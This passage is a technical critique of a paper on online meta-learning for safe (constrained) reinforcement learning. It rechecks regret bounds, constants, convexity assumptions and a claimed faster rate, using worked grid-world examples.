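$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t(\phi_t)=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(D_t(\phi_t)-D_t(\phi^*)\big)}_{\text{outer regret, divided by }T}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t(\phi^*)}_{D^{*2}}.$$

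The first sum is the static regret of the meta-learner, which measures how much worse it does than if it had used $\phi^*$ from the beginning. If the functions $D_t$ are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, and their slope is at most $L$, then standard online methods keep the regret below $L^2(\ln T+1)/\mu$. Two such methods, given in Lemma 1, are online gradient descent and follow-the-regularised-leader, which picks the starting point that minimises the sum of the past $D_t$ plus a stabilising penalty.

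Call the resulting bound on the average divergence $X$, so that

$$X=\frac{L^2(\ln T+1)}{\mu T}+D^{*2}.$$

What remains is to choose $\alpha$ to minimise $2X/(\alpha M)+4\alpha K$. The minimum is where the two terms are equal, at $\alpha=\sqrt{X/(2MK)}$, and it gives

$$\bar R_i\le\sqrt{\frac{32KX}{M}},\qquad\text{which is of order}\qquad\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T}+D^{*2}}.$$

More updates within each task shrink the whole bound. More tasks shrink only the first term under the second root.

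Khattar and colleagues write $\sqrt8$ where the constant should be $\sqrt{32}$. At their choice of $\alpha$, each of the two terms equals $\sqrt{8KX/M}$, but the proof appears to count only one of them. The sum is twice as large, so achieving the stated guarantee takes four times as many updates.

The smaller constant is still correct when action values are exact, but for a different reason. In the single-task proof, the total reward shortfall of the policies that passed CRPO's check, plus the total excess cost of those that failed, is at most $MB/2$, where $B$ is CRPO's bound. If the user sets the tolerance to $B/2$ instead of $B$, each failed policy adds more than $B/2$ to that total, so the policies that passed have an average shortfall of at most $B/2$. At least one policy must pass, since $M$ failures would exceed the $MB/2$ limit. Both halves of the guarantee therefore hold with $B/2$,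 which turns $\sqrt{32}$ into $\sqrt8$. The larger tolerance is useful only with estimated values, where the proof needs many policies to pass.

### What the similarity term measures

In each state, the best common starting policy is the average of the tasks' optimal policies, with more weight on tasks whose optimal policy spends more time there. This follows from a property that Khodak and colleagues prove for a class of divergences that includes KL.

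Suppose the robot meets 50 six-cell buildings whose owners allow no contact with the wet cell. In 49 of them the wet cell is on the bottom row, so the robot must first go up. In the last one it is on the top row, so the robot should go right. The two kinds of building require different moves only in the starting cell, because the two routes share no other cell except the station. The best common starting policy goes up with probability 0.98 and right with probability 0.02. Since the starting cell has a visitation weight of 0.1, the divergence is $0.1\times(-\ln0.98)\approx0.002$ in each of the 49 buildings and $0.1\times(-\ln0.02)\approx0.39$ in the last one. The average is $D^{*2}\approx0.0098$.

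In this family, a value near 0.01 therefore means that one building in fifty requires a different first move. If the two kinds of building were equally common, $D^{*2}$ would be 0.069. The value stays small because the best move differs between the two kinds at only one choice, which the robot makes once. Tasks that required different moves throughout a long trip would have a much higher value.

If a task has several optimal policies, Khattar and colleagues define $D^*$ by the worst case, the selection of policies that makes the tasks look least similar. Once the robot has reached the station, it can stay there by pushing right or down, since walls block both moves, and the choice affects neither reward nor cost. The station carries about 0.66 of the visitation weight, so a selection that pushes right in half of the buildings and down in the other half adds about $0.66\ln2\approx0.46$. This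 puts $D^{*2}$ above 0.45, even though the tasks are nearly identical.

The proof does not need this convention, because it holds for whichever optimal policies the meta-learner receives. Khodak and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as taking the solution closest to a reference point. The same rule would bring the figure for the buildings back to 0.0098.

### How large the bound is

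Consider a larger floor of 16 cells with four moves and $\gamma=0.9$, and let $T$ be so large that the learning term has vanished. Then $K=64/0.001=64{,}000$, and the bound is

$$\sqrt{32\times64{,}000}\;\frac{D^*}{\sqrt M}\approx\frac{1431\,D^*}{\sqrt M}.$$

If no move has a reward or cost above 1, no total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, so a bound above 10 is uninformative. When $D^{*2}=1$, the bound drops below 10 only after about 20,500 updates per task. When $D^{*2}=0.01$, it drops below 10 after about 205 updates per task, but reducing it to 1, a tenth of the largest possible total, takes about 20,500.

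The baseline is an agent with no experience, which starts by choosing uniformly among its moves. Its divergence is at most $\ln|A|$, or 1.39 for four moves, so $D^{*2}\le\ln|A|$ for every family of tasks. Since the required number of updates is proportional to the divergence, meta-learning needs $D^{*2}/\ln|A|$ times as many updates as the guarantee for a uniform start requires. With four moves, this is only 28% fewer updates when $D^{*2}=1$, but about 139 times fewer when $D^{*2}=0.01$.

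| Average divergence | Updates for a bound of 10 | Updates for a bound of 1 | Updates for a bound of 1, sharper constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (uniform start) | 28,400 | 2,840,000 | 6,930 |
| 1 | 20,500 | 2,050,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,050 | 205,000 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 205 | 20,500 | 50 |

The last column uses the halved tolerance and the tighter error term from Hoeffding's lemma, both of which are valid when action values are exact. Together they give a bound of $\frac{D^*}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt{2M}}$, or about $71D^*/\sqrt M$ here. Fifty updates per task is practical, but 20,500 is often too many. Most of Lemma 1's apparent weakness on this floor therefore comes from loose constants. The relative saving from similarity is the same in every column because it does not depend on the constants.

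### Whether the losses are strongly convex

The $\log T$ in Lemma 1 depends on the losses being strongly convex. If they are only convex, online gradient descent generally guarantees regret of order $\sqrt T$, so the learning term would shrink as $1/\sqrt T$ instead of $(\log T)/T$. Khattar and colleagues derive strong convexity from their Assumption 1, which requires every start to give each action a probability of at least some $\varrho>0$, but this derivation does not hold in general.

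In a single state with optimal probabilities $p_a$ and starting probabilities $q_a$, the divergence as a function of $q$ is a constant minus $\sum_ap_a\ln q_a$, and its curvature along $q_a$ is $p_a/q_a^2$. If the optimal policy never takes action $a$, this curvature is zero for any $q$. If the optimal policy avoids two or more actions, moving probability between them doesn't change the divergence. For example, if the best move is always up, a start with probabilities 0.7 for up and 0.1 for each other move has a divergence of $-\ln0.7\approx0.36$, and so does a start with 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05.

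Such flat directions exist whenever the optimal policy is deterministic in some state and there are at least three actions. A random optimal policy can also have them. For example, the best policy on the original six-cell floor goes right with probability 0.2 and up with probability 0.8, leaving two moves unused. Assumption 1 does not help because it limits the start, while the curvature depends on the optimal policy.

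According to a footnote in the same paper, the meta-learner adjusts the scores $\theta(s,a)$ of a softmax policy, not its probabilities, which partly solves this problem. In terms of scores, the loss in one state is a constant plus $\ln\sum_ae^{\theta_a}-\sum_ap_a\theta_a$. The second sum is linear, so the curvature comes entirely from the first term and depends only on the starting policy. The curvature in a direction $v$ is the variance of $v_a$ when the action is drawn from the starting policy. This is zero if all the $v_a$ are equal, which is harmless because adding the same constant to every score leaves the policy unchanged. For directions that sum to zero, Assumption 1 ensures that the curvature is at least $\varrho$ times the squared length of $v$.

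But the full loss weights each state by the time the optimal policy spends there, which can be zero. If a robot is forbidden to touch the wet cell, its optimal policy never visits that cell, so the scores there don't affect the loss. The claim that a single $\mu>0$ holds for all states and tasks therefore also fails when the loss is treated as a function of the scores.

The rate still holds. A task that gives a state zero weight adds no regret there, so the meta-learner can run a separate copy of gradient descent in each state and set its step size based on the total weight the state has received so far. Khodak and colleagues quote a theorem for losses whose curvature varies from round to round. Applied to each state, it gives a total regret of order $(|S|/\varrho)\log T$, although the factor $1/\varrho$ is 100 when $\varrho=0.01$.

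Methods for log loss do better. Log loss is the penalty $-\ln q$ for assigning probability $q$ to the outcome that occurred, and up to a constant, $D_t$ is a weighted average of such penalties. Therefore $e^{-D_t(\phi)}$ is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the starting probabilities, which is concave. This property, called exp-concavity, is weaker than strong convexity and holds even when the optimal policy is deterministic. For such losses, a method that averages all possible starts, weighting each by $e^{-\text{its total past loss}}$, has regret at most $d\,(1+\ln(T+1))$, where $d$ is the number of free parameters. Khodak and colleagues use this method for step sizes and warn that it is inefficient in high dimensions because it requires an integral over every parameter.

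For starting policies the integral has a closed form. Let $N(s,a)$ be the sum, over past tasks, of the optimal policy's visitation weight in state $s$ times its probability of action $a$. The next start is

$$\phi(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)+1}{\sum_{a'}N(s,a')+|A|}.$$

This is the old rule of adding one to every count before computing frequencies. In the first building, all counts are zero, so the starting policy is uniform. After 100 buildings in which the best first move is up, the count for "up" in the starting cell is 10, because each building adds its weight of 0.1. The next starting policy then goes up there with probability $11/14\approx0.79$.

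The added one is essential because a plain average of past policies would choose "up" with certainty after those 100 buildings, and would then incur an infinite loss at the first building that called for "right". Khodak and colleagues prove a regret of order $\log T$ for plain averaging, even with divergences that are not convex, but their proof requires the divergence to have a bounded slope. *Meta-Learning Adversarial Bandits* (2022) reports that the existing ARUBA results did not apply to its methods because the slope, and sometimes the divergence itself, is unbounded near the edge of the action space.

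With the add-one rule, Lemma 1 keeps its rate without assuming strong convexity or a fixed minimum probability $\varrho$. The lemma also omits the extra divergence that this minimum causes. It defines $D^{*2}$ as a minimum over all policies, but its meta-learner may use only starting policies that respect $\varrho$. If all tasks share one deterministic optimal policy, $D^{*2}$ is zero, but with four actions and $\varrho=0.01$ the best permitted starting policy still has a divergence of $-\ln0.97\approx0.03$. That is three times the value of $D^{*2}$ in the most favourable row of the table.

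The explicit constant also shows how many tasks "large $T$" means. On the 16-cell floor, $d=16\times3=48$, so the learning term is at most $48\,(1+\ln(T+1))/T$. This bound is 0.38 after 1,000 tasks, far above a $D^{*2}$ of 0.01, and takes about 57,000 tasks to fall to 0.01. The guarantee becomes better than that of a uniform start after about 220 tasks. These are worst-case figures for tasks in any order, and a real sequence may be easier. They still suggest that the number of tasks, rather than their similarity, will often limit the guarantee.

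### Whether slack in one task can hide excess in another

TACV lets slack in one task cancel excess in another, but Lemma 1 holds unchanged if slack counts as zero. CRPO returns only policies that passed the check, so with exact action values the excess in task $t$ is at most that task's tolerance $\eta_t$. The average excess, with slack counted as zero, is therefore at most the average tolerance, which the proof bounds.

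The lemma used for this step appears to contain a misprint. It bounds the cost of the optimal policy minus the cost of the returned policy, and a returned policy with a very high cost would easily satisfy that bound. The proof uses CRPO's check, which gives the intended statement $J_{t,i}(\hat\pi_t)-d_{t,i}\le\eta_t$.

Even when the average tolerance is small, the tolerance for one task can be very large. The appendix asserts that $D_t(\phi^*)\le D^{*2}$ for each task, but this is true only of the average. Among the 50 buildings, the odd one has a divergence about 40 times the average. Suppose the meta-learner has already found the best common start, and each task has 7,500 updates, which makes the average bound equal to 1. The bound is then 0.6 in an ordinary building and about 20 in the odd one. Since no total there can exceed 10, the bound guarantees nothing for that building.

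The user still has to set $\eta_t$ without knowing $D_t(\phi_t)$, because in Lemma 1 the user learns the optimal policy only after the task. Knowing $D^{*2}$ is not enough to determine $D_t(\phi_t)$, since $D^{*2}$ is an average over tasks.

One response is to set the tolerance for the worst case, but the violation bound would then not improve when tasks are similar. With $\varrho=0.01$, the divergence can be as high as $\ln100\approx4.6$. On the 16-cell floor, a tolerance of 1 that is safe for every such task requires about 9.4 million updates, even with the step size chosen for the worst case, compared with 20,500 at a divergence of 0.01.

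The other response is to set the tolerance to the average bound and accept that some tasks will need more. In the 50 buildings, a tolerance of 1 is enough for 49. In the remaining building, CRPO may find no policy that passes, but any policy it does find exceeds the limit by at most 1. A tolerance that is too low therefore removes the guarantee that CRPO returns a policy, and the guarantee on reward, but does not permit a larger violation. In general, at most one task in $k$ can have a divergence above $k$ times the average, so a user can reduce the number of failures by loosening the tolerance. With the step size from Lemma 1, a tolerance of twice the average bound covers at least two tasks in three, and a tolerance of five times the average bound covers at least eight in nine.

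For fairness constraints, even a small average violation may be unacceptable. Khattar and colleagues suggest that their analysis could bound the average violation of a fairness constraint across tasks in reinforcement learning. They cite *Fairness-Aware Online Meta-Learning*, by Zhao, Chen and Thuraisingham (2021), as exploring similar ideas in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They also caution that violating a fairness constraint can mean discriminating against real people, and that the first deployments may need extra safeguards, such as deliberately pessimistic estimates.

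## Estimated policies, drifting tasks and learned step sizes

Lemma 1 assumes that the meta-learner receives each task's optimal policy once the task is over. In practice it has only the policy that CRPO returned and a log of the moves that the robot made while learning. Khattar and colleagues use these in place of the missing information. The true loss of a starting policy $\phi$ in task $t$ is the divergence $D_t(\phi)$ from Lemma 1, now written

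$$f_t(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\mid\phi)(s)\big],$$

and the meta-learner works instead with

$$\hat f_t(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat\nu_t}\big[D_{KL}(\hat\pi_t\mid\phi)(s)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi_t$ is the returned policy and $\hat\nu_t$ is an estimate of how that policy divides its time among the states. The substitution adds an error that more tasks do not average away. The same paper extends the framework to tasks that drift and to step sizes that the meta-learner chooses itself. For that extension it claims a faster rate, which does not survive a check of the algebra.

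### Three sources of error

Write $\tilde\nu_t$ for the true visitation distribution of the returned policy. The error then splits into three parts:

$$f_t(\phi)-\hat f_t(\phi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\nu_t^*}[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\nu_t}[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)]}_{A}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\nu_t}[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu_t}[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)]}_{B}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu_t}[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*|\phi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\nu_t}[D_{KL}(\hat\pi_t|\phi)]}_{C}.$$

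Part $A$ arises because the returned policy visits different states from the optimal one, part $B$ because the meta-learner has to estimate those visits from the log, and part $C$ because the two policies choose different actions.

On the six-cell floor, the best policy goes right with probability 0.2. Suppose CRPO returns a policy that goes right with probability 0.119, and the initial policy splits its first move evenly, chooses among all four moves at random in the wet cell, and matches the best policy elsewhere. The true loss is 0.0442. The returned policy visits the wet cell less often than the best policy does, which makes $A=0.0101$. If the estimate gives the starting cell a weight of 0.11 instead of 0.1, then $B=-0.0019$. The returned policy is also further from an even split than the best policy is, so $C=-0.0149$. The parts partly cancel and sum to an error of $-0.0067$. The theorem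 must hold even when they don't cancel, so it uses the sum of their absolute values, which is 0.0269 here.

### Estimating visits with DualDICE

Part $B$ depends on how well the meta-learner can work out where the returned policy goes. The log mixes moves from all $M$ policies that CRPO tried, so its raw frequencies describe the whole run. In the ten-policy run on the floor plan, the robot went right from the starting cell on about 22% of trips, while the returned policy does so on 11.9%. To correct for this, the meta-learner needs the ratio

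$$\omega(s,a)=\frac{d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)},$$

the frequency of a state–action pair under the returned policy divided by its frequency in the log. For "right" in the starting cell the ratio is $0.119/0.222\approx0.54$, and for "up" it is about 1.13.

Older methods multiply the ratios of action probabilities along a trip, and such products vary wildly. Twenty ratios of 1.2 multiply to 38, and twenty ratios of 0.8 to 0.01. DualDICE, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids these products. It looks for a function $z(s,a)$ that minimises

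$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[x(s,a)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[z(s_0,a_0)\big],\qquad x(s,a)=z(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[z(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $(s,a)$, and the returned policy picks $a_0$ and $a'$. If we average $x$ along the returned policy's own trips with discounted weights, each $z$ cancels against the one from the step before, and only $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}[z(s_0,a_0)]$ is left. The objective is therefore the sum over all pairs of $\frac12d^{\mathcal D}x^2-d^{\hat\pi}x$. Each term is smallest when $x=d^{\hat\pi}/d^{\mathcal D}$, the ratio that the meta-learner wants. Yet the objective involves only logged moves, starting states and the returned policy's choice of actions, all of which are available.

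The expectation over next states is hard to estimate inside the square because the log usually contains only one next state for each state-action pair. DualDICE avoids this problem by introducing a second function $\zeta$ and using the identity $\frac12x^2=\max_\zeta(x\zeta-\frac12\zeta^2)$. The expression being maximized is linear in $x$, so one observed next state is enough.

With about $M^2$ logged moves, Khattar and colleagues bound part $B$ by a term of order

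$$\sqrt{\frac1M+\epsilon_{opt}+\epsilon_{approx}}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{approx}$ is the error from restricting $z$ and $\zeta$ to a class of functions, such as neural networks of a certain size, and $\epsilon_{opt}$ is the error from not solving the minimisation exactly. Larger networks reduce $\epsilon_{approx}$ but tend to increase $\epsilon_{opt}$. With $k$ steps of stochastic gradient descent, $\epsilon_{opt}$ shrinks as $1/k$.

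The bound also requires the log to cover every pair that the returned policy visits, and it requires $\omega$ to be bounded. The coverage is automatic because CRPO returns a policy that it has already run. If each of the $M$ policies contributed an equal share of the log, $\omega$ is at most $M$, and it is close to 1 when the policies resemble each other. Small tables could use a simpler method, which is to count the returned policy's own visits. That policy ran for at least about $M$ rounds, so the counts would already give an error of order $1/\sqrt M$, as long as its trips restarted often enough. DualDICE is more useful when there are too many states to count.

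### From a small loss of reward to a similar policy

Parts $A$ and $C$ require the returned policy to be close to an optimal one. CRPO's theorem guarantees only a small optimality gap and a small constraint violation, and a policy can earn nearly the optimal reward while behaving quite differently from an optimal policy. If the detour earned 0.899 instead of 0.729, a robot that always took it would earn at most 0.001 less than any mixture of the two routes.

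The proof therefore needs to know how steeply reward falls as a policy moves away from the optimum. Picture the lost reward as the height of a landscape with the optimal policies at the bottom. If the ground is never too flat for its height, a walker who always takes the steepest way down reaches the bottom after a short walk. The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz inequality makes this exact. For a function $f$ with minimum 0, it provides an increasing function $h$ with $h(0)=0$ such that, near the minimum,

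$$\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\ge\frac{1}{h'(f(x))}.$$

Under gradient flow, $f$ decreases at rate $\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$ and $h(f)$ at rate $h'(f)\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. The second rate is at least $\lVert\nabla f\rVert$, the speed of the flow, so the length of the path is at most the initial value of $h(f)$. The distance to the minimum is therefore at most $h$ evaluated at the lost reward.

The inequality can fail for a function that oscillates infinitely often near its minimum. Assumption 2 excludes such functions by requiring rewards, costs and policies to be definable in an o-minimal structure. Such a structure is a family of sets that contains the solutions of polynomial equations and is closed under unions, complements, products and projections. Its subsets of the number line are all finite unions of points and intervals. The function $\sin(1/x)$ is therefore not definable, because it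 has infinitely many isolated zeros near $x=0$. Polynomials, exponentials and ordinary neural networks are definable. So are the expected total rewards and costs of a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, because they are ratios of polynomials in the policy's probabilities.

A complication is that the returned policy may exceed the limits, in which case it is not in the landscape at all. The proof relaxes the limits by an amount of order $1/\sqrt M$, follows the path to an optimum of the relaxed task, and then bounds the distance from there to an optimum of the original task. Adding part $B$ gives Theorem 3.1:

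$$\big|f_t(\phi)-\hat f_t(\phi)\big|\le\epsilon_t,\qquad\epsilon_t\text{ of order }\;h\!\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\Big)+\frac{1}{\sqrt M}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{opt}}+\sqrt{\epsilon_{approx}},$$

for every start that gives each action some minimum probability.

The theorem gives no rate for $h$, and the assumption allows very slow rates. The table shows how many updates it takes to halve the bound on distance if the lost reward is of order $1/\sqrt M$.

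| Lost reward at distance $x$ from the optimum | Bound on distance for a loss of $u$ | Updates needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $u$ | 4 times as many |
| $x^2$ | $u^{1/2}$ | 16 times as many |
| $x^{10}$ | $u^{1/10}$ | About a million times as many |
| $e^{-1/x^2}$ | $1/\sqrt{\ln(1/u)}$ | $M^4$ instead of $M$, so $10^{12}$ instead of 1,000 |

The proof also has two weak steps. The first measures distance between the scores of softmax policies, but a deterministic optimal policy would need infinite scores. The second assumes that every smooth function on a bounded set has a bounded slope, but the slope of $\sqrt x$ on the interval from 0 to 1 grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

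For tasks with finitely many states and actions, linear programming avoids both problems and gives a rate. Reward and costs are linear in the occupancy measure, the frequency of each state–action pair, so the optimal occupancy measures form a set with flat sides. A theorem Alan Hoffman proved in 1952 bounds the distance from a point to such a set by a constant times the amount by which the point violates the inequalities that define the set. Here those inequalities are the cost limits and the requirement to earn the optimal reward. CRPO's policy violates each by order $1/\sqrt M$, so its occupancy measure is within order $1/\sqrt M$ of the set. The logarithm in the KL divergence adds a factor of $\log M$, so $\epsilon_t$ is of order $(\log M)/\sqrt M$ plus the DualDICE errors.

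The constant can still be large. On the floor plan, if a policy within the limit loses reward $g$, its probability of going right is off by $g/0.171$, or about $5.8g$. If the detour were worth 0.899, the probability would be off by $1{,}000g$. A user who doesn't know the task cannot compute this constant in advance, so even with this version the user doesn't know how large $\epsilon_t$ is.

### The static guarantee with estimated losses

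The meta-learner now runs online gradient descent on $\hat f_t$ instead of $f_t$. Khattar and colleagues call this inexact online gradient descent, because each step follows a slightly wrong slope. Let $\mathcal E_T=\sum_t\epsilon_t$ be the total inexactness. Their Lemma 2 bounds the static regret, measured with the true losses, by a term of order $\sqrt T+\mathcal E_T$. Substituting this into the averaging argument of Lemma 1 gives Theorem 3.2, for TAOG ($i=0$) and TACV ($i\ge1$):

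$$\bar R_i\;\text{ is at most of order }\;\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\hat D^{*2}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{T}+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}},$$

where the empirical task similarity $\hat D^{*2}$ is the smallest average of $\hat f_t(\phi)$ that one common start can achieve.

The term $\mathcal E_T/T$ is an average, not a total that more tasks dilute. If each task has the same number of updates and contributes an error of 0.03, then $\mathcal E_T$ is 30 after 1,000 tasks and 300 after 10,000, and $\mathcal E_T/T$ is 0.03 in both cases. Even when the tasks are identical, the bound levels off at order $\sqrt{0.03/M}$, whereas the bound in Lemma 1 would go to zero. Only better learning or better estimation within each task reduces this error. (The paper's introduction gives the inexactness term as $\mathcal E_T/\sqrt T$, which would grow with the number of tasks. The theorem and its proof have $\mathcal E_T/T$.)

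On the 16-cell floor, with many tasks and $D^{*2}=0.01$, Lemma 1 gives a bound of 1 after about 20,500 updates per task. If the empirical similarity is also 0.01 and the average error is 0.03, the quantity under the root quadruples, and so does the number of updates required, to about 82,000. This assumes a constant of 1 in front of $\mathcal E_T/T$. The constant in the proof is at least 2, because the error enters once through the regret and once through replacing $f_t$ with $\hat f_t$ at the best common start.

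A more direct argument pays only once and also learns faster. Since $f_t(\phi_t)\le\hat f_t(\phi_t)+\epsilon_t$ for every start,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^Tf_t(\phi_t)\le\hat D^{*2}+\frac{\text{regret on the }\hat f_t}{T}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{T}.$$

The estimated loss is a weighted log loss, so the add-one rule applies to it, with the returned policies and estimated visits as counts. The regret is then of order $\log T$, so the average regret is of order $(\log T)/T$, as in Lemma 1, instead of $1/\sqrt T$. The meta-learner can mix in a small share of the uniform distribution to keep every probability above the minimum that Theorem 3.1 requires. With four moves and a minimum of 0.01, this adds at most 0.04 to the average regret.

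The empirical similarity $\hat D^{*2}$ can be small even when the tasks are not alike. If CRPO makes only a few small updates, every returned policy stays near its initial policy. If all tasks also start from the same initial policy, $\hat D^{*2}$ is close to zero whatever the tasks require. The theorem remains valid, since the returned policies are far from optimal and $\mathcal E_T$ is large. But a user can compute $\hat D^{*2}$ and cannot compute $\mathcal E_T$, so a low value of $\hat D^{*2}$ may reflect too little learning rather than similar tasks.

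Theorem 3.2 also requires a step size that depends on $\hat D^{*2}$ and $\mathcal E_T$ for the whole task sequence, which are unknown when the first task begins.

### Tasks that drift

Task similarity does not depend on the order of the tasks. Suppose the robot meets 100 buildings where its first move must be up, followed by 100 where its first move must be right. The best fixed start splits evenly between the two moves, which gives $D^{*2}=0.069$, and the value is the same if the two kinds of building alternate. But in the original order, a start that switched from up to right after the hundredth building would suit every task.

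Khattar and colleagues therefore compare the meta-learner with a sequence of starts $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_T$, and define task-relatedness as

$$V_\psi^2=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_t^*}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_t^*\mid\psi_t)(s)\big].$$

The empirical version $\hat V_\psi^2$ uses the returned policies and estimated state visitation distributions. For the sequence that switches once, $V_\psi^2=0$. With a fixed initial policy, the smallest possible value of $V_\psi^2$ is $D^{*2}$.

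A sequence that can change freely can make $V_\psi^2$ zero by copying each optimal policy, so a bound must also include a term for how much the sequence moves. The path length $\mathcal P_T=\sum_{t\ge2}\lVert\psi_t-\psi_{t-1}\rVert$ is the sum of the distances between successive starts, and the squared path length $\mathcal S_T=\sum_{t\ge2}\lVert\psi_t-\psi_{t-1}\rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. We can compare them using 101 six-cell buildings whose owners' cost limits range from 0 to 1. Only the first move matters, and the optimal probability of going right equals the cost limit.

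| How the limit changes | Path length | Squared path length |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 in 100 equal steps | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| From 0 to 1 in one jump | 1.4 | 2 |
| Back and forth between 0 and 1, 100 times | 141 | 200 |

Slow drift hardly registers in the squared path length, and constant switching makes both measures grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

Lemma 3 states that the dynamic regret is at most of order

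$$\min\big(\mathcal S_T+\mathcal E_T,\;\mathcal P_T+\tilde{\mathcal E}_T\big),\qquad\tilde{\mathcal E}_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{\epsilon_t}.$$

The square root magnifies small errors. If every $\epsilon_t$ is 0.01, then after 1,000 tasks $\mathcal E_T$ is 10 and $\tilde{\mathcal E}_T$ is 100. Both grow in proportion to $T$ when $M$ is fixed, so the average dynamic regret need not vanish even if the tasks stop changing.

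The appendix proves a weaker result than the lemma states. The lemma describes one gradient step per task, but the proof requires enough steps to halve the squared distance to the latest task's best start, apart from estimation error. This may take 70 steps if each removes only 1% of that squared distance. The extra steps need no new data, only more computation. The proof also adds a term when the best permitted start lies at the edge of the permitted set, as it does for a deterministic optimal policy.

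Strong convexity is a more serious problem because it fails in states that the optimal policy never visits. In those states, a gradient step is not guaranteed to move the starting point closer to the comparator. The static bound can use the add-one rule instead, but Lemma 3 depends on this contraction.

The lemma's comparators are also each task's own best start, for which $V_\psi^2$ is already zero apart from the effect of the minimum probability. The lemma therefore does not support trading a larger $V_\psi^2$ for a smoother comparator, although the later corollary uses it that way. An older type of bound, which goes back to Martin Zinkevich's 2003 work, does support this trade. It requires only convexity and a bounded slope, holds for any comparator sequence, and gives dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{T(1+\mathcal P_T)}$ if the gradient step is tuned to the path length. Estimated losses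 add a multiple of $\mathcal E_T$. For the buildings that switch once, the first part of the average regret shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. For alternating buildings, it does not shrink if the comparator follows every switch, and a fixed comparator, with $V_\psi^2=0.069$, gives a better guarantee.

Gradient descent handles alternating buildings poorly because it follows past tasks instead of predicting the next one. In *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, Yuan and colleagues address predictable change, where the next task depends on the current one through a Markov process. They treat choosing the starting parameters for each task as a reinforcement learning problem, with tasks as the states and the parameters for the next task as the actions. In principle, such a learner could discover that the two kinds of building alternate.

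### Two learners in parallel

To avoid fixing the step size in advance, Khattar and colleagues treat it as a second quantity to learn. They start from CRPO's bound with estimated action values and multiply it by $M$:

$$U_t(\phi,\alpha)=\frac{c_1}{\alpha}f_t(\phi)+\alpha\big(c_2M+c_4\sqrt M\big)+c_3\sqrt M.$$

The constants are $c_1=2$, $c_2=4|S||A|/(1-\gamma)^3$, $c_3=(3+(1-\gamma)^2)/(1-\gamma)^2$ and $c_4=3/(1-\gamma)^2$, with rewards and costs of at most 1 per move.

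Because $\alpha$ only rescales $f_t$, the best starting policy does not depend on the step size, and the two can be learned separately. After each task, one learner, INIT, updates the starting policy from $\hat f_t$. The other, SIM, puts the estimated divergence of the starting policy just used into $U_t$ and updates the step size. If a task needed a large change of policy, SIM's gradient pushes the step size up for the next one.

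Let $U_{init}$ bound INIT's dynamic regret and $U_{sim}$ bound SIM's static regret. For any fixed step size $\kappa$, SIM's total loss is at most $U_{sim}$ above the loss of using $\kappa$ throughout. Replacing INIT's starts with the comparators then costs at most $c_1U_{init}/\kappa$, and replacing true losses with estimated ones costs at most $c_1\mathcal E_T/\kappa$. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^TU_t(\phi_t,\alpha_t)\le U_{sim}+\frac{c_1}{\kappa}\big(U_{init}+\mathcal E_T+T\hat V_\psi^2\big)+T\kappa\big(c_2M+c_4\sqrt M\big)+Tc_3\sqrt M.$$

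This is Theorem 3.3, except that the published statement omits the constant $c_1$. Khattar and colleagues write $L(\kappa^*)$ for the minimum of the right side over $\kappa$ and bound TAOG and TACV by $L(\kappa^*)/T$. Each $U_t$ is $M$ times the bound for its task, so dividing by $MT$ instead gives a much stronger result. TACV has a further term of order $1/\sqrt M$ from estimation error, which neither learner can influence.

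With SIM, the user does not need to know $\hat D^{*2}$, $\mathcal E_T$ or the path length before choosing a step size, but still has to choose CRPO's tolerance in advance.

### Checking the claimed faster rate

Corollary 1 applies Theorem 3.3 with inexact online gradient descent for both learners. Its main term is

$$\frac{1}{M^{3/4}\sqrt T}\sqrt{\frac{U_{init}+\mathcal E_T}{T}+\hat V_\psi^2},$$

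and Khattar and colleagues attribute the improvement over Theorem 3.2 to the adaptive step size. With 10,000 updates and 100 tasks, the factor in front is 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for $1/\sqrt M$.

$U_t$ rules out such a rate. For any starting point and step size, $U_t/M$ contains $c_3/\sqrt M$, so no average of the $U_t/M$ terms can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt M$.

The full calculation, which is not in the paper, takes only a few lines. Let $W=c_1(U_{init}+\mathcal E_T+T\hat V_\psi^2)$. The part of the bound that depends on $\kappa$ is

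$$\frac W\kappa+T\kappa\big(c_2M+c_4\sqrt M\big).$$

It is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

$$\kappa^*=\sqrt{\frac{W}{T(c_2M+c_4\sqrt M)}},$$

where its value is $2\sqrt{WT(c_2M+c_4\sqrt M)}$. Dividing everything by $MT$, and dropping $c_4\sqrt M$ because it is small beside $c_2M$, gives

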